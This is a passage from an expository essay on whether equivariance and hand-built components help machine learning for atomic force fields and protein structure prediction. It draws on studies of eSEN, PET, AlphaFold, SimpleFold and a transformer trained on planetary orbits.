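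Many equivariant networks also use features of higher order, which describe in finer detail how something varies with direction. A feature of order ℓ has 2ℓ + 1 components, so a network that goes up to order four carries 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 9 = 25 numbers where a plain one carries one. Combining them takes many small, specialised multiplications, but graphics processors are fastest at a few very large ones. Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025) report in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* that equivariant networks can run 10 to 100 times slower than plain ones, though some of that comes from less optimised code.

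### Better exponents on the forces between atoms

To simulate a molecule in motion, chemists need the force on every atom at each of many tiny time steps. The usual quantum-mechanical method, density functional theory, is accurate but very slow for large systems, so researchers train neural networks to imitate it. The networks take the positions and types of the atoms and predict the energy of the whole system and the force on each atom.

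Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four network designs on up to 34 million molecules, showing each molecule once. In all four, atoms exchange information with their neighbours in several rounds, an approach called message passing. The plain network can use the relative positions of atoms without restriction, while the other three have rotational symmetry built in.

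| Network | Geometry it works with | Exponent for computation | Loss cut by 10 times the computation | Loss cut by 10 times the training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message passing | Relative positions, without constraint | 0.142 | 28% | 38% |
| EGNN | Vectors | 0.173 | 33% | 46% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 44% | 53% |
| eSEN | Features up to order four | 0.403 | 60% | 65% |

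The advantage grows with scale. According to the fits, the plain network's loss is 2.4 times eSEN's at 10¹⁶ operations and 4.4 times at 10¹⁷. The last column matters in practice because it measures training time on identical hardware, which includes the time spent on the slow operations. The differences are smaller there, but the order is the same.

The plain network still scaled worse than eSEN when it was trained on randomly rotated molecules. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained the plain network for 100 passes over 1% of the data, its exponent fell to 0.10, and it later began to overfit. Randomly rotating the molecules restored the exponent to 0.14, so rotated copies were as useful as fresh molecules, but eSEN's exponent was still 0.38 in the same setting. Penalising the plain network for breaking the symmetry barely changed its exponent and took six times as much computation per example.

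It is unclear why the exponent should change at all. One theory relates it to the number of dimensions along which the data can vary. A molecule of 20 atoms has 60 coordinates, and ignoring its orientation removes only three of them. If the exponent is inversely proportional to the number of dimensions, it should rise by about 5%, but it nearly tripled between the plain network and eSEN.

The four networks differ in more than symmetry, however. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all respect rotations, yet their exponents range from 0.17 to 0.40. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also compared two versions of eSEN with the same symmetry. The exponent was 0.35 for the version limited to order two and 0.40 for the version that goes up to order four. So respecting rotation may account for only a small part of the improvement, and richer descriptions of geometry for the rest.

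### Plain networks that keep up

*Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors* (Kreiman, Bai and colleagues, 2025) adapts the transformer design of Meta's Llama 2 language model by removing the information about word order and giving the model the raw coordinates of atoms. The model first learned to predict molecules written as sequences of tokens, with positions, forces and energies rounded into bins. It then learned to predict unrounded energies and forces. Both stages used randomly rotated molecules.

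The largest transformer had a billion parameters and trained on 4 million molecules, using about as much computation as an eSEN network with 6 million parameters. On molecules with new compositions, its average energy error was 9% lower than eSEN's (118 versus 130 thousandths of an electronvolt), but its force error was about 41% higher (18.4 versus 13.0 thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström, which is a ten-billionth of a metre). The transformer took 17 milliseconds to process 100 atoms, while eSEN took 26.

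Kreiman and colleagues call this accuracy competitive, which is fair for energies but overstates the accuracy for forces, which most simulations mainly rely on. When they simulated ten molecules, the transformer's distances between atoms were closer than eSEN's to those of a larger reference model. The transformer's bigger force errors therefore seem to have done little harm in these simulations, though ten molecules is a small test.

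The trained transformer had also picked up some structure that designers usually build in. Attention between two atoms fell with their distance r, roughly as 1/r² in the early layers, like electrostatic force, and as 1/r in the later ones, like electrostatic energy. Much of the drop came between 6 and 12 ångströms, where designers of message-passing networks often set a fixed limit on which atoms count as neighbours. In the later layers, isolated atoms attended to more distant atoms than crowded ones did, which a fixed limit doesn't allow.

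The resemblance could be a coincidence, because attention weights are not forces. To check, Kreiman and colleagues trained new networks after replacing the real energies with artificial ones that fell with distance as 1/r, 1/r² or 1/r⁴. Attention fell faster when the artificial energy did, so the attention pattern does reflect the law behind the data. The match improved with more data and larger networks.

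In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) tested PET, a plain network that applies a transformer to each atom's neighbourhood and learns rotational symmetry in training, on practical tasks. A version with 730 million parameters practically tied with eSEN at identifying stable crystals, scoring 0.924 against 0.925, and had a lower error on thermal conductivity, at 0.119 against 0.170. On a collection of molecules, a 190-million-parameter version had lower energy errors than eSEN in all seven categories and lower force errors in all but two, water and amino acids surrounded by water. PET needed three times as many passes through the molecular data, but each took less computation, and Bigi and colleagues estimate that the total was about the same. The trained network also balanced speed and accuracy very well.

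A smaller PET, with 14 million parameters, had higher force errors than a small eSEN in six of the seven categories. The plain network thus went from mostly worse to mostly better as both designs grew, the opposite of what would be expected from Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's curves. However, the comparison covers only two sizes of each design and doesn't match their computation, so it can't establish a scaling exponent.

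Without the constraint, PET made a mistake that an equivariant network can't make. Titanium atoms can form a cubic crystal that is unstable at low temperature but so symmetrical that all the forces cancel. An equivariant network predicts no force, so the simulated crystal stays as it is. PET's predictions were slightly asymmetrical, so the crystal shifted into a different arrangement. This can help someone looking for stable materials, but not someone studying the original crystal. Averaging the predictions over a grid of rotations reduces such errors, and PET's crystal scores include this averaging.

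### Why the studies disagree

Three of these studies tested the equivariant network eSEN. It increasingly outperformed the plain network in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's experiments, had mixed results against Kreiman and colleagues' transformer, and did slightly worse overall than PET. Since the equivariant network was much the same each time, differences in the quality of the plain networks probably explain much of the disagreement.

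Ngo and Ravanbakhsh compared their equivariant networks with a fairly weak plain network. Adding layers made the plain network worse, a known problem with message passing, while the equivariant networks improved up to 12 or more layers. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried standard transformers but gave up on them because training was unstable. Kreiman and colleagues had the same problem and dealt with it by using large batches, limiting the size of each update, and restarting with a lower learning rate when a run failed.

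If Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's curves continued to about 10²⁰ operations, the budget that Kreiman and colleagues used, the plain network's loss would be roughly 27 times eSEN's. In Kreiman and colleagues' experiment, the force errors differed by a factor of 1.4, and the transformer had lower energy errors than eSEN. The two studies used different selections of molecules, and Kreiman and colleagues trained on a smaller dataset, repeated many times, which may have limited eSEN's performance. Still, a discrepancy this large suggests that the exponent of 0.14 is specific to one plain design, and that better plain designs improve faster as computation increases.

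The result also depends on whether the networks are compared at equal parameter counts or equal computation. In Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's experiments, eSEN did about 32 times as many operations per parameter as the plain network, because equivariant networks reuse each parameter many times. A comparison at equal parameter counts therefore gives the equivariant network far more computation. At equal computation the plain network can be much larger, which is why it had a billion parameters and the equivariant network had 6 million.

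A network's errors on energies and forces don't fully predict how useful it will be. Physical forces conserve energy, and a network's forces are guaranteed to do the same if it calculates each one as the slope of its predicted energy. Predicting forces directly is two to three times faster. Bigi and colleagues found that direct-force networks were often at least as accurate on test data but did worse in practical calculations. They recommend direct forces mainly as a first stage of training, and would therefore relax rotational symmetry but restore energy conservation in the finished network.

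### Which symmetries can a network learn from transformed copies?

PET still has two other symmetries built in. It ignores the order of the atoms, and it uses relative positions, so shifting the whole structure doesn't change its predictions. Bigi and colleagues explain this choice by estimating how many transformed copies of each structure a network would need to learn each symmetry. They assume an atom has to move about 0.1 ångström before the energy changes noticeably, so the copies must be about that close together.

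| Symmetry | Copies needed | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion through a point | 2 | The original and its inverted version |
| Rotation | About 20,000 | An atom 4 ångströms from the centre can be anywhere on a sphere, which has room for 4π × 4² / 0.1² separate positions |
| Reordering 30 neighbours | 30!, or about 2.7 × 10³² | One copy for every possible order |
| Translation | Unlimited | The structure can be anywhere in space |

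The figure of 20,000 for rotation is probably too low by this method, because it counts only where one atom can go. The structure can also turn around the line from the centre to that atom. At the same spacing, this gives about 250 positions for each of the 20,000, or 5 million in all. Large datasets reduce the need for copies, though, because they contain similar groups of atoms in many orientations.

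The estimates fit what designers do. Nearly all modern networks for atoms build in translation and reordering symmetry, while several leave rotation to training. This choice also saves computation. A transformer has reordering symmetry without extra operations if its designers leave out information about each input's place in the sequence, whereas building in rotational symmetry requires the slow operations.

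But a network can also learn a general procedure, which requires far fewer copies. Kreiman and colleagues showed this for reordering by giving their transformer an artificial numbering of the atoms. Shuffling the numbers changed the predicted energy by less than 5 thousandths of an electronvolt on average, under 5% of the network's ordinary error. The transformer could not have seen every order in training, because 30 atoms can be numbered in 30! ways.

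*How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues, 2026) looked for such procedures in very small transformers, with two blocks of one attention head each. The networks classified three-dimensional shapes given as sets of points. With only 16 transformed copies of each shape, they became approximately invariant to rotation, translation and changes of scale. Combinations of these transformations required more copies. Transformations that change angles, such as shearing or uneven stretching, were much harder, even with many copies.

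The networks also usually recognised shapes that had moved further than any in training, which Bigi and colleagues' estimate would not predict. The attention weights show how this worked for translation. Every point attended mostly to the same landmark point, and the network then subtracted approximately that point's position. It had learned to use relative coordinates, which designers of molecular networks usually build in. For example, if the first point on a line is the landmark, points at 5, 7 and 8 become 0, 2 and 3, and so do points at 105, 107 and 108.

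The networks handled rotation through a different property of attention. Attention compares two points using a product that can act much like the dot product, which depends only on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them. For example, the dot product of (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 1, and it is still 1 after a quarter-turn moves the points to (0, 1) and (−1, 1). In the trained networks, the attention weights hardly changed when the shape rotated. To handle changes in scale, the networks relied on a standard step that normalises the size of each vector.

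This helps explain why plain transformers do so well on molecules. Attention and normalisation, which language transformers also use, happen to suit the most common symmetries of physical space. But classifying shapes requires much less precision than predicting forces, and Santos-Escriche and colleagues tested vector predictions only briefly.

### What remains after a network has learned to rotate

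Shen and colleagues measured how quickly plain networks learn rotational symmetry in tasks with molecules. Their method is to rotate a molecule, let the network predict, rotate the prediction back, and repeat this for several rotations. A perfectly equivariant network gives the same answer every time. For squared error, the loss splits exactly into two parts:

L = (error of the average prediction) + (spread of the predictions around their average)

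If the true value is 1.0 and a model predicts 1.1 and 1.3 for two rotations of the same input, the average prediction is 1.2. Its squared error is 0.04 and the predictions' variance is 0.01, so the total loss is 0.05, and broken symmetry accounts for 20% of it.

In real networks, that share usually fell to 2% or less within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps. For a network that predicted forces, it fell to about 0.1% a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. It fell early even when the training set had only 500 molecules, although it rose again later. Symmetry was easier to learn than the task because the corresponding part of the loss had a much smoother surface. In a network that generates protein structures, the share fell just as early but rose again for the later stages of generation, and was about 6% at one of those stages after a million training steps.

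Shen and colleagues conclude that the penalty for a plain network's imperfect symmetry is small, so a plain network may do better for the same training time unless equivariant networks become faster. This is reasonable, but they measured only how much a trained network would gain from averaging its predictions over all rotations, not how well a network that was equivariant from the start would have learned the task.

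The results on colliding objects suggest that this difference matters. Even with unlimited data, the equivariant network had half the loss of the plain one, whereas averaging a plain network's predictions would typically remove only a few per cent. These figures come from different tasks, so they are not directly comparable. But when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tried averaging on atomic forces, it improved only the prefactor, with little further gain after a few rotations. Plain networks soon learn to give nearly consistent answers, so an equivariant network's main advantage, where it has one, seems to lie in its internal features.

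*Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (Elhag, Raja and colleagues, 2025) tests whether training alone can improve those features. The team added a small network to predict how a transformer's internal vector for a molecule will change when the molecule rotates, and penalised the transformer when that prediction failed. After five passes over a million molecules, the force error was 255 thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström, compared with 600 for ordinary augmentation. With 4 million molecules, the advantage on forces remained, but the advantage on energy per atom almost disappeared. The runs were short, their errors were far above those of fully trained networks, and the method processes each molecule twice. Still, the training goal on internal vectors helped, whereas Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's penalty on the final predictions left the exponent almost unchanged.

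Researchers could separate the effect of symmetry from that of geometry directly by giving a plain transformer the features that eSEN uses and letting it combine them freely. If its exponent rose towards 0.40, designers could keep the geometric features and drop the slow, constrained operations.

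## Did protein structure prediction need its hand-built parts?

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and the shape largely determines what a protein does. Nobody can read a list of 300 amino acids and picture the shape, so a network that can predict it has an ability people lack. But data is scarce, because determining one structure in the laboratory can take months or years. By 2021, researchers had determined the structures of about 100,000 different proteins. If Welling is right that human knowledge has to make up for scarce data, hand-built parts should help here.

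DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had several components designed for proteins. In 2020 it entered CASP14, a blind test on structures that were not yet public. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that AlphaFold 2's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. DeepMind later removed one of the protein-specific components, and in 2025 Apple built a fairly accurate predictor with almost none of them.

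### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for related proteins from other organisms and lining up their sequences so that matching positions share a column. Suppose the amino acids at positions 12 and 80 touch in the folded protein. If a mutation makes one larger, the protein may stop working unless the other becomes smaller, so the two columns tend to change together in the relatives that survive. Positions that vary together are therefore probably close in space, even if they are far apart in the chain.

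The network also keeps a table with an entry for every pair of positions. Each entry is a list of numbers describing how the two amino acids relate. For a protein with 256 amino acids, the table has 65,536 entries. In each of 48 blocks, the network uses the aligned sequences to update the table and uses the table to help determine which positions in the sequences attend to each other.

The triangle updates rely on a fact of geometry. If amino acid i is 4 ångströms from k, and k is 5 from j, then i and j must be between 1 and 9 ångströms apart. AlphaFold 2 therefore revises the entry for each pair using the entries that link both members to a third amino acid. It does this in two ways. Triangle multiplication, in simplified form, is

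change in zᵢⱼ = Σₖ aᵢₖ bⱼₖ

where zᵢⱼ is the table entry for i and j, and the network calculates a and b from the entries for the other two sides of the triangle. Triangle attention is a weighted average over entries in the same row or column, with weights

wᵢⱼₖ proportional to exp(Qzᵢⱼ · Kzᵢₖ / √d + bⱼₖ)

Here bⱼₖ is a separate number that comes from the third side. Without it, this would be ordinary attention along the rows and columns of the table, as *The Annotated AlphaFold2* (2026) points out. Leela's developers added a similar term for pairs of chess squares. The updates take a lot of computation because they combine every pair of amino acids with every possible third one, which makes almost 17 million combinations for a chain of 256.

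The table can violate the rules of geometry. AlQuraishi (2021), in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, writes that the triangle updates make it easy for related distances to influence each other, and he considers this a better way to use knowledge than a hard constraint.

The last component, the structure module, places the protein in space. It treats each amino acid as a rigid body with a position and orientation, and starts with all of them at the same point. The module generates a few points around each amino acid, and the attention weights between two amino acids are larger when their points are close together. Distances don't change when the whole protein rotates, so the attention weights don't either, and the module is equivariant, meaning that rotating its input rotates its output in the same way. The network then feeds the predicted structure back into its input and repeats the process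 three more times, which Jumper and colleagues call recycling.

### What each part contributed

Before DeepMind published the details of AlphaFold 2, some researchers expected its equivariant module to account for much of its success. Dauparas and Fuchs (2020), in *AlphaFold 2 & Equivariance*, called the module an important building block that had likely contributed.

Jumper and colleagues tested this with ablations, removing parts of the design and measuring the accuracy of what was left. AlphaFold 2 was almost as accurate without its equivariant attention, a result that shocked AlQuraishi, who reviewed the paper and had built an earlier structure predictor. Accuracy dropped considerably only when the network also lost recycling. The two seem to be partial substitutes, since both give the network a chance to improve a rough structure.

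AlQuraishi also says removing recycling alone makes almost no difference, and concludes that the equivariant layers are very efficient for their size. A reader of his post objected that the published chart shows a large drop without recycling. Jumper and colleagues write that recycling contributes markedly to accuracy, which supports the reader's objection.

The equivariant module also handled a smaller part of its problem than an equivariant network that predicts the forces between atoms. A sequence has no orientation, and the pair table describes relations that stay the same when the protein rotates. Rotation matters only in the last stage, when the network has already determined most of the structure.

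The aligned sequences mattered much more. When Jumper and colleagues left out two large sequence databases, accuracy fell by 6.1 points on a 100-point scale, although leaving out either one alone lowered it by less than a point. Accuracy hardly changed for most proteins, but it fell by more than 20 points for a few. It falls substantially when a protein has fewer than about 30 aligned sequences, and having more than 100 helps only a little.

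Hayes and Krishnan (2025), in *Quantifying the Role of OpenFold Components in Protein Structure Prediction*, switched off parts of the trained OpenFold network and tested it on 154 proteins. They scored predictions by TM-score, which measures how well two overall shapes match, with 1 being a perfect match. Skipping triangle attention made little difference to the predictions for most proteins. Skipping triangle multiplication did little harm to some predictions and a lot to others, and skipping both led to poor predictions. The most important kind of attention was the one that compares related sequences at the same position. When the network kept just this kind of attention, the typical score fell by only 0.089.

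The largest losses, 0.77 and 0.83, came from skipping the simple feed-forward layers that every transformer has. This doesn't show that those layers are the key to predicting protein structure, because the rest of the network had learned to depend on them and Hayes and Krishnan did not retrain it after each cut. Jumper and colleagues did train networks with only one kind of triangle update, and found that either kind was enough for high accuracy, though having both was better.

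### What AlphaFold 3 removed

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, drugs and other molecules. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) explain in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* that AlphaFold 2's structure module described positions in terms specific to amino acids, which were awkward to extend to molecules in general. They had also found that removing most of the module's complexity had only a modest effect on AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

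They replaced it with a diffusion model, the type of network that many image generators use. During training, the model receives atom coordinates with random noise added and learns to predict the true coordinates. Removing a little noise teaches it the details of chemical bonds, and removing a lot teaches it the overall shape. To make a prediction, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. This part of the network has no built-in equivariance, so it learns about rotation from randomly rotated examples.

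AlphaFold 3 keeps the pair table and the triangle updates, in 48 blocks much like the old ones. It processes the aligned sequences less, using only four simpler blocks, but it is still less accurate on proteins with few relatives. It predicts both complexes and single proteins more accurately than the version of AlphaFold 2 for protein complexes. Too much changed between the two systems for this comparison to isolate the effect of dropping equivariance, but it shows that a leading system can work without equivariance.

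DeepMind therefore removed the component that built in an exact symmetry and kept the triangle updates, which give only a loose geometric hint. Even an exact symmetry may not need to be built in, because a network can easily learn it from rotated copies of its training examples, as plain networks for molecules have shown. Learning to combine thousands of uncertain clues about distances into one consistent shape seems harder, and the triangle updates help with that.

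Later systems have kept reducing the built-in parts. Pairmixer, from 2026, drops triangle attention but keeps triangle multiplication. It matches similar systems on standard tests and takes about a third less computation to train. This fits what Hayes and Krishnan found when they skipped each part.

### Wrong-handed molecules and overlapping atoms

AlphaFold 3, the freer design, makes some mistakes that a chemist would not. Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, which are mirror images with the same distances between their atoms. AlphaFold 3 receives a reference structure with the correct handedness, but its predictions don't always match it. In one case, it turned a sugar-like molecule into another with a different arrangement at a single carbon atom. It also sometimes puts atoms on top of each other, and in the worst cases entire chains overlap.

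Abramson and colleagues dealt with this mostly by choosing among predictions. In a test on 428 proteins with small molecules attached, they generated 25 predictions for each and divided a prediction's score by 100 if the small molecule had the wrong handedness or overlapped the protein. Even so, 4.4% of the chosen predictions had handedness errors. A penalty for overlaps also reduced their number, and almost all those that remained were in very large complexes of proteins with DNA or RNA.

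AlphaFold 2 avoided these errors by describing amino acids as rigid bodies and by penalizing impossible chemistry during training. AlphaFold 3 dropped most of these measures so that it could handle any molecule. Equivariance to rotation would not have prevented the errors, because no rotation turns a left-handed molecule into a right-handed one.

AlphaFold 3 also tended to predict compact structure in regions of proteins that have no fixed shape. Abramson and colleagues greatly reduced this error by adding to the training data predictions from the older AlphaFold, which has more hand-built parts and represents such regions as long, loose loops.

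AlphaFold 3's accuracy for antibodies kept improving up to 1,000 runs with different random starting points. Generating many predictions and picking the best is a form of search, so its best antibody results don't measure how accurate it is in a single run.

### SimpleFold

In *SimpleFold*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a standard transformer could predict protein structures without aligned sequences, a pair table, triangle updates or equivariance. They trained their largest model, which has 3 billion parameters, on about 9 million structures.

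SimpleFold learns by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. Training mixes the true coordinates x with random noise ε:

xₜ = t·x + (1 − t)·ε

The time t runs from 0, which is pure noise, to 1, which is the finished structure. The network takes xₜ as input and learns to predict the velocity x − ε, where x is the finished structure and ε is the noise. For example, if an atom's true coordinate is 8 and the noise is 2, then at t = 0.25 the input is 3.5 and the network should predict 6. Moving at that velocity for the remaining 0.75 takes the atom to 8. A second training term penalises errors in the distances between nearby atoms, and the network learns rotational symmetry from randomly rotated training structures.

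The design still includes some knowledge of chemistry. The network groups atoms by amino acid, its first and last layers only let atoms attend to others nearby in the chain, and it receives a standard shape for each amino acid from rule-based chemistry software. Its information about related proteins comes from ESM2, a language model trained to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences.

Wang and colleagues compared SimpleFold with AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold, which also uses ESM2 but has a pair table and triangle updates. The results table gives average TM-scores on 183 proteins from CAMEO22 and 70 harder ones from CASP14.

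| Model | Source of evolutionary information | Pair table and triangle updates | CAMEO22 | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Aligned sequences | Yes | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | Language model | Yes | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | Language model | No | 0.803 | 0.611 |
| SimpleFold, 700 million | Language model | No | 0.829 | 0.680 |
| SimpleFold, 1.6 billion | Language model | No | 0.835 | 0.712 |
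| SimpleFold, 3 billion | Language model | No | 0.837 | 0.720 |

The comparison with ESMFold is the most useful for judging the triangle updates, because ESMFold and SimpleFold get their evolutionary information from the same language model. ESMFold is slightly better on the easier proteins and SimpleFold on the harder ones. AlphaFold 2's large lead on the harder proteins probably comes mostly from its aligned sequences, since ESMFold also has triangle updates and is just as far behind.

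Larger versions of SimpleFold perform better, especially on CASP14, but the gains are slowing. The CASP14 score rose from 0.674 at 360 million parameters to 0.720 at 3 billion, but the step from 1.6 to 3 billion added only 0.008, even though the larger model also had over four times as many training structures. If the score kept rising at the average rate between 360 million and 3 billion parameters, SimpleFold would need roughly 800 billion to match AlphaFold 2. A better language model would probably be a more efficient way to close the gap. SimpleFold and ESMFold fail on some of the same proteins, usually by getting the local pieces right but arranging them wrongly, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to ESM2, the language model both use.

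The blog post *Is attention all you need for protein folding?* describes SimpleFold as a little less accurate than AlphaFold 2 but much faster. The accuracy gap is small on CAMEO22 but larger on CASP14, and the speed depends on the settings. One pass through AlphaFold 2 takes about 22 times as much arithmetic as one pass through the largest SimpleFold, but SimpleFold made 500 passes per protein in these tests. With 500 passes, the largest SimpleFold takes 37 seconds for a chain of 256 amino acids, compared with 8 seconds for AlphaFold 2, and the two take the same time for a chain of 1,024. The smaller versions are much faster, and SimpleFold doesn't have to search sequence databases first.

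It also needs many steps to make an accurate prediction. The 700-million-parameter version does as well with 200 steps as with 500, but with 50 its CAMEO22 score falls from 0.829 to 0.654.

### Learning from a structured teacher

About 98% of the structures that the largest SimpleFold trained on were predictions from AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold rather than laboratory results. Both of those models have the triangle updates that SimpleFold lacks. By training on their outputs, a technique called distillation, SimpleFold may only have copied a skill that hand-built parts had made possible.

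Wang and colleagues tested this with the 700-million-parameter version. They trained it on laboratory structures alone, had it predict more structures, and trained a new copy on the first model's confident predictions. Then they repeated the process.

| Training structures | CAMEO22 | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory structures only | 0.785 | 0.606 |
| Also its own predictions, after two rounds | 0.805 | 0.649 |
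| Also predictions by AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold | 0.829 | 0.680 |

Learning from itself gave the plain transformer about half the benefit of learning from the structured teachers. It reached about the level of RoseTTAFold, a hand-designed system from 2021 that scored 0.780 and 0.654. So a general network can learn to fold proteins fairly well without a structured teacher, but these runs scored far below AlphaFold 2. They also had a little indirect help, because their sequences came from a collection that Wang and colleagues had filtered by the structured models' confidence.

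The CAMEO22 scores of the main models may be somewhat too high. Wang and colleagues limited the laboratory structures to those from before May 2020, but they don't describe checking whether the millions of predicted structures included test proteins. SimpleFold could therefore have trained on AlphaFold 2's prediction for a protein that it later had to fold. The runs that used only its own predictions don't have this problem.

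AlphaFold 2 used distillation too. Jumper and colleagues had an early version predict about 356,000 structures, and the final version drew three-quarters of its training examples from that set. But the early version had the same design as the final one and had learned from structures determined in the laboratory. Jumper and colleagues also report that the design reached high accuracy without distillation.

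SimpleFold's dependence on ESM2 counts in favour of general learning, because ESM2 is itself a transformer that learned from raw protein sequences without any information about their shapes. Its value comes from its training rather than a special design, as with the trained visual encoders that help language models read documents.

Learning a good representation for the first time seems to be harder than copying one. AlphaFold 2 had few laboratory structures to learn from, and its built-in parts let it learn more from each one. Once it worked, it could predict millions of structures from easily obtained sequences, and with that much data a plain transformer could learn much of the same skill. AlphaGo Zero didn't need another model to supply its training data, because the rules of Go provide unlimited correct data from the start. Protein folding has no equivalent rules that a computer can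 apply with little computation.

A model trained on another model's predictions also inherits that model's limits. The predicted structures in SimpleFold's training data were filtered for confidence, so they include few proteins that AlphaFold 2 struggles to predict. This may be one reason SimpleFold falls further behind on the hardest proteins.

### Physics or recall?

A system that had learned the physics of proteins could predict what happens when conditions change. Jumper and colleagues report that AlphaFold 2 correctly predicts some proteins that only fold around a haem group, the iron-containing molecule in blood, although its input doesn't include the haem. That is useful to biologists, but a simulation of the protein chain alone should not produce that shape. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape the protein would have in the database, where the haem is present. AlphaFold 3 makes a similar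 mistake with cereblon, a protein that is open on its own and closes around certain drugs. It predicts the closed form with or without the drug.

Standard tests provide little evidence on this question because their proteins are often similar to ones in the training data. The 428 structures that Abramson and colleagues used to test the binding of small molecules were newer than the training data, but nobody had removed those that closely resembled structures in that data. In a related test on molecules that form a chemical bond with the protein, removing such structures would have left only five groups of similar structures.

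In 2025, Peter Škrinjar and colleagues collected 2,600 newer structures of proteins bound to small molecules and sorted them by similarity to the training data. AlphaFold 3 and similar systems were accurate when the training data included a close match and much less accurate when it did not. The researchers concluded that the systems largely memorise how molecules bind.

Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tried a more direct test the same year. They took an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, and replaced every amino acid in the binding pocket with glycine, the smallest one. This removes most of what holds ATP in place, but all four systems they tested, including AlphaFold 3, still put it in the same spot. When they filled the pocket with a bulky amino acid instead, the systems still tended to put ATP there, sometimes with overlapping atoms.

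The glycine test is a little unfair. These systems have to put the molecule somewhere, and they learned from molecules that did bind, so they can't predict that one wouldn't. The overlapping atoms are harder to excuse, since two atoms can't occupy the same place regardless of the training data.

Folding a single chain seems to depend less on recall. Wang and colleagues tested SimpleFold on 62 proteins that biologists had designed on computers. These proteins have no evolutionary relatives, and their structures were too recent to be in SimpleFold's training data. SimpleFold scored 0.877 on average, compared with 0.850 for AlphaFold 2, on a measure of how many amino acids are close to their correct positions. Designed proteins tend to be more regular than natural ones, but both networks must have learned something general about which shapes a chain can take.

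The hand-built parts would not have helped much with the binding tests. Triangle updates push distances toward being consistent with one another, but they contain nothing about electric charge or why one molecule sticks to another. AlphaFold 3 had to learn both from examples, as a plain transformer would.

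## Do general networks learn how a domain works, or only how to predict it?

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which let him predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later derived the same ellipses from a law of gravity that also applies to moons, comets and falling apples. Both could predict orbits, but only Newton's law extended to new problems. A network that predicts well could have learned something like Kepler's ellipses or something like Newton's law. The protein predictors that kept placing ATP in a pocket unable to hold it seem closer to Kepler's ellipses. Planetary orbits allow a cleaner test, because researchers can simulate as many as they like and already know the correct law.

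### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a standard transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. The network had 109 million parameters, about as many as the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2. Each training sequence listed the positions of up to ten planets at regular intervals, and the network learned to predict what came next. On new solar systems, its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule repeating the planet's last position, and a hundred steps ahead it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

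To find out what lay behind these predictions, Vafa and colleagues devised an inductive-bias probe. The idea is to see how the network generalises from only a few examples:

1. Choose a candidate world model, which assigns a state to every input. For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies.
2. Make up a small dataset of 100 inputs whose labels depend only on the state.
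3. Train a copy of the network briefly on this dataset and record its predictions for other inputs.
4. Repeat this 100 times with different made-up labels.
5. Check whether inputs with similar states get similar predictions across the 100 copies, and compare the result with that of a learner that receives the true state.

A simpler version uses walks along a row of five squares. Starting from the first square, "right, right, left" and "stay, right" both end on the second, so a network that tracks the walker's position should give both walks the same label. One score measures how consistently the network treats walks that end on the same square, and another measures how well it separates walks that end on different squares. On both scales, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A trained transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, although every move it predicted was legal. An LSTM, an older kind of network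 that reads one item at a time and updates a running memory, scored 0.78 and 0.92. A running memory suits this task because it can store the walker's position and update it after each move.

The transformer's predictions about orbits were often similar for very different states and different for very similar ones. Vafa and colleagues then tested it on gravity directly by training it to predict the force on a planet. To find the law implied by its predictions, they used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. They did this for five samples of solar systems, which they called galaxies. In the formulas, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

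| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

The formulas have nothing in common with Newton's law or with each other, and three of them leave out the distance. When Vafa and colleagues gave the true states to a simple method that copies the nearest known examples, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples.

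The formulas may make the network look worse than it was, because this kind of search can return something bizarre when the numbers are noisy. The force on each planet was also hard to infer from its orbit. That force is proportional to the planet's mass, which barely affects the orbit because the simulated planets don't pull on one another. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two true forces from each test system in the training data. They also tried a version with two bodies of similar mass, where the implied law was F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is still wrong, although the force does weaken with distance.

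### Ellipses from a long memory, forces from a short one

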